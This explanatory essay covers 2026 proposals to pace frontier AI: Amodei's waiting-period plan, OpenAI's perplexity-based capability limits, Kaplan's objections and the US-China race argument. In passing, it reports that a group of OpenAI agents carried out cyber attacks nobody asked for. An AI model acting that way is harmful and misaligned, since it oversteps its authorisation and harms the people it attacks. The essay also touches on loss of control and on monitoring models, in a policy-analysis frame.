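In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI was close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because companies and countries were under pressure not to slow down alone. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown.

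Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyber attacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
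2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking it.

In November Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, outlined a law that would include a waiting period before a new model could help improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days but that Anthropic adopted only 14 for itself. The company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

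Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. In his example, dangerous AI is six generations of models away, so six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is closer to the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

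OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how capable models become rather than how quickly they improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on a series of limits and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), they also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had significantly hurt its competitive position. Their essay named no outside body to check compliance.

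### How would anyone measure capability?

A limit on capability requires a way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model, after its first and largest stage of training, predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments, so a lower score means better prediction.

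OpenAI measures perplexity on its own unpublished computer code and reports the logarithm, called the loss. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and says that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, which is some evidence that a lower loss reflects greater ability. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not pass the first limit until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough to meet an agreed standard.

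Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in December with two main objections. Each company tests its models on its own code, which may be easier or harder to predict than another's, so their scores are not comparable. The score also does not reflect later stages of training. For example, GPT-4o and o1, two earlier OpenAI models, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but Anthropic's index of ability rates them at 127 and 142.5.

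Kaplan therefore expects companies under such a cap to put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for successful answers. He thinks this could be more dangerous. The superpowers responded similarly to the 1972 limits on missile launchers, by putting more warheads on each missile.

An outside body could solve the first problem by giving every company's models the same secret test, if the companies let it examine unreleased models. The second problem is harder, because a new training method may improve abilities that the test does not measure. Kaplan also wants evaluators to work inside the companies, where they could see such a method in use. A rival government would have to trust those evaluators too, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let in evaluators it suspects of working for the other.

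### Would a limit hand the lead to China?

In Washington, the main objection to these plans is that China would not slow down. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with President Trump that whoever wins AI wins. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. If they halve their pace and Chinese companies do not, the lead disappears in a year. If AI can improve itself, a government that falls behind even briefly may never catch up.

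The race models partly support the sceptics. Gan finds that when one company slows down, its rivals slow down by less, so the company gives up much of its advantage for a modest gain in safety. A slowdown would also delay new medicines and better cyber defences, and make a careless competitor more likely to build the most powerful system.

The sceptics can also point out that an agreement with China might not bind both sides equally. American companies would find it hard to hide cheating from journalists, courts and employees who sign open letters. A Chinese project under military control would face much less scrutiny, and the tools to inspect it are not ready. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme while bound by a treaty that banned such programmes. Beijing might even welcome a limit as a way to hold back a technology in which it lagged, as Trachtenberg says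 Moscow did with missile defences.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts part of this case, rejecting a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposes instead to slow China, chiefly by keeping advanced chips from it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. On the figures above, a slowdown of 10% instead of half would preserve some lead for five years, even without export controls.

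The sceptics' argument is stronger against a large slowdown by one country than against a mutual limit that each side can check. The sceptics also assume that the winner of a race would control the system it built. If racing makes a loss of control likely, a country may gain very little by finishing first.

Export controls make Amodei's plan safer for the United States but less acceptable to China. In his September essay calling for a slowdown, he also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Beijing dismissed the essay in those terms. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry described his warning about China as fearmongering. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to refuse the missile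 freeze proposed in 1964.

The choice between limiting speed and limiting capability matters for the same reason. Suppose one country's AI scores 100 on some scale and its rival's scores 80, and each gains 20 points a year. If both agree to gain only 10 points a year, the gap stays at 20 points, but the follower goes from one year behind to two. If they instead agree to stop at 140, the leader gets there in two years and the follower catches up a year later.

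A limit on the speed of AI development therefore suits the leader, but a ceiling on capability gives the follower a reason to sign. The United States would have to decide whether it feared an uncontrolled race enough to let China catch up. Stronger powers have accepted parity before, in the Washington Naval Treaty and the INF Treaty, but in both cases each side could see or inspect what the other was building.
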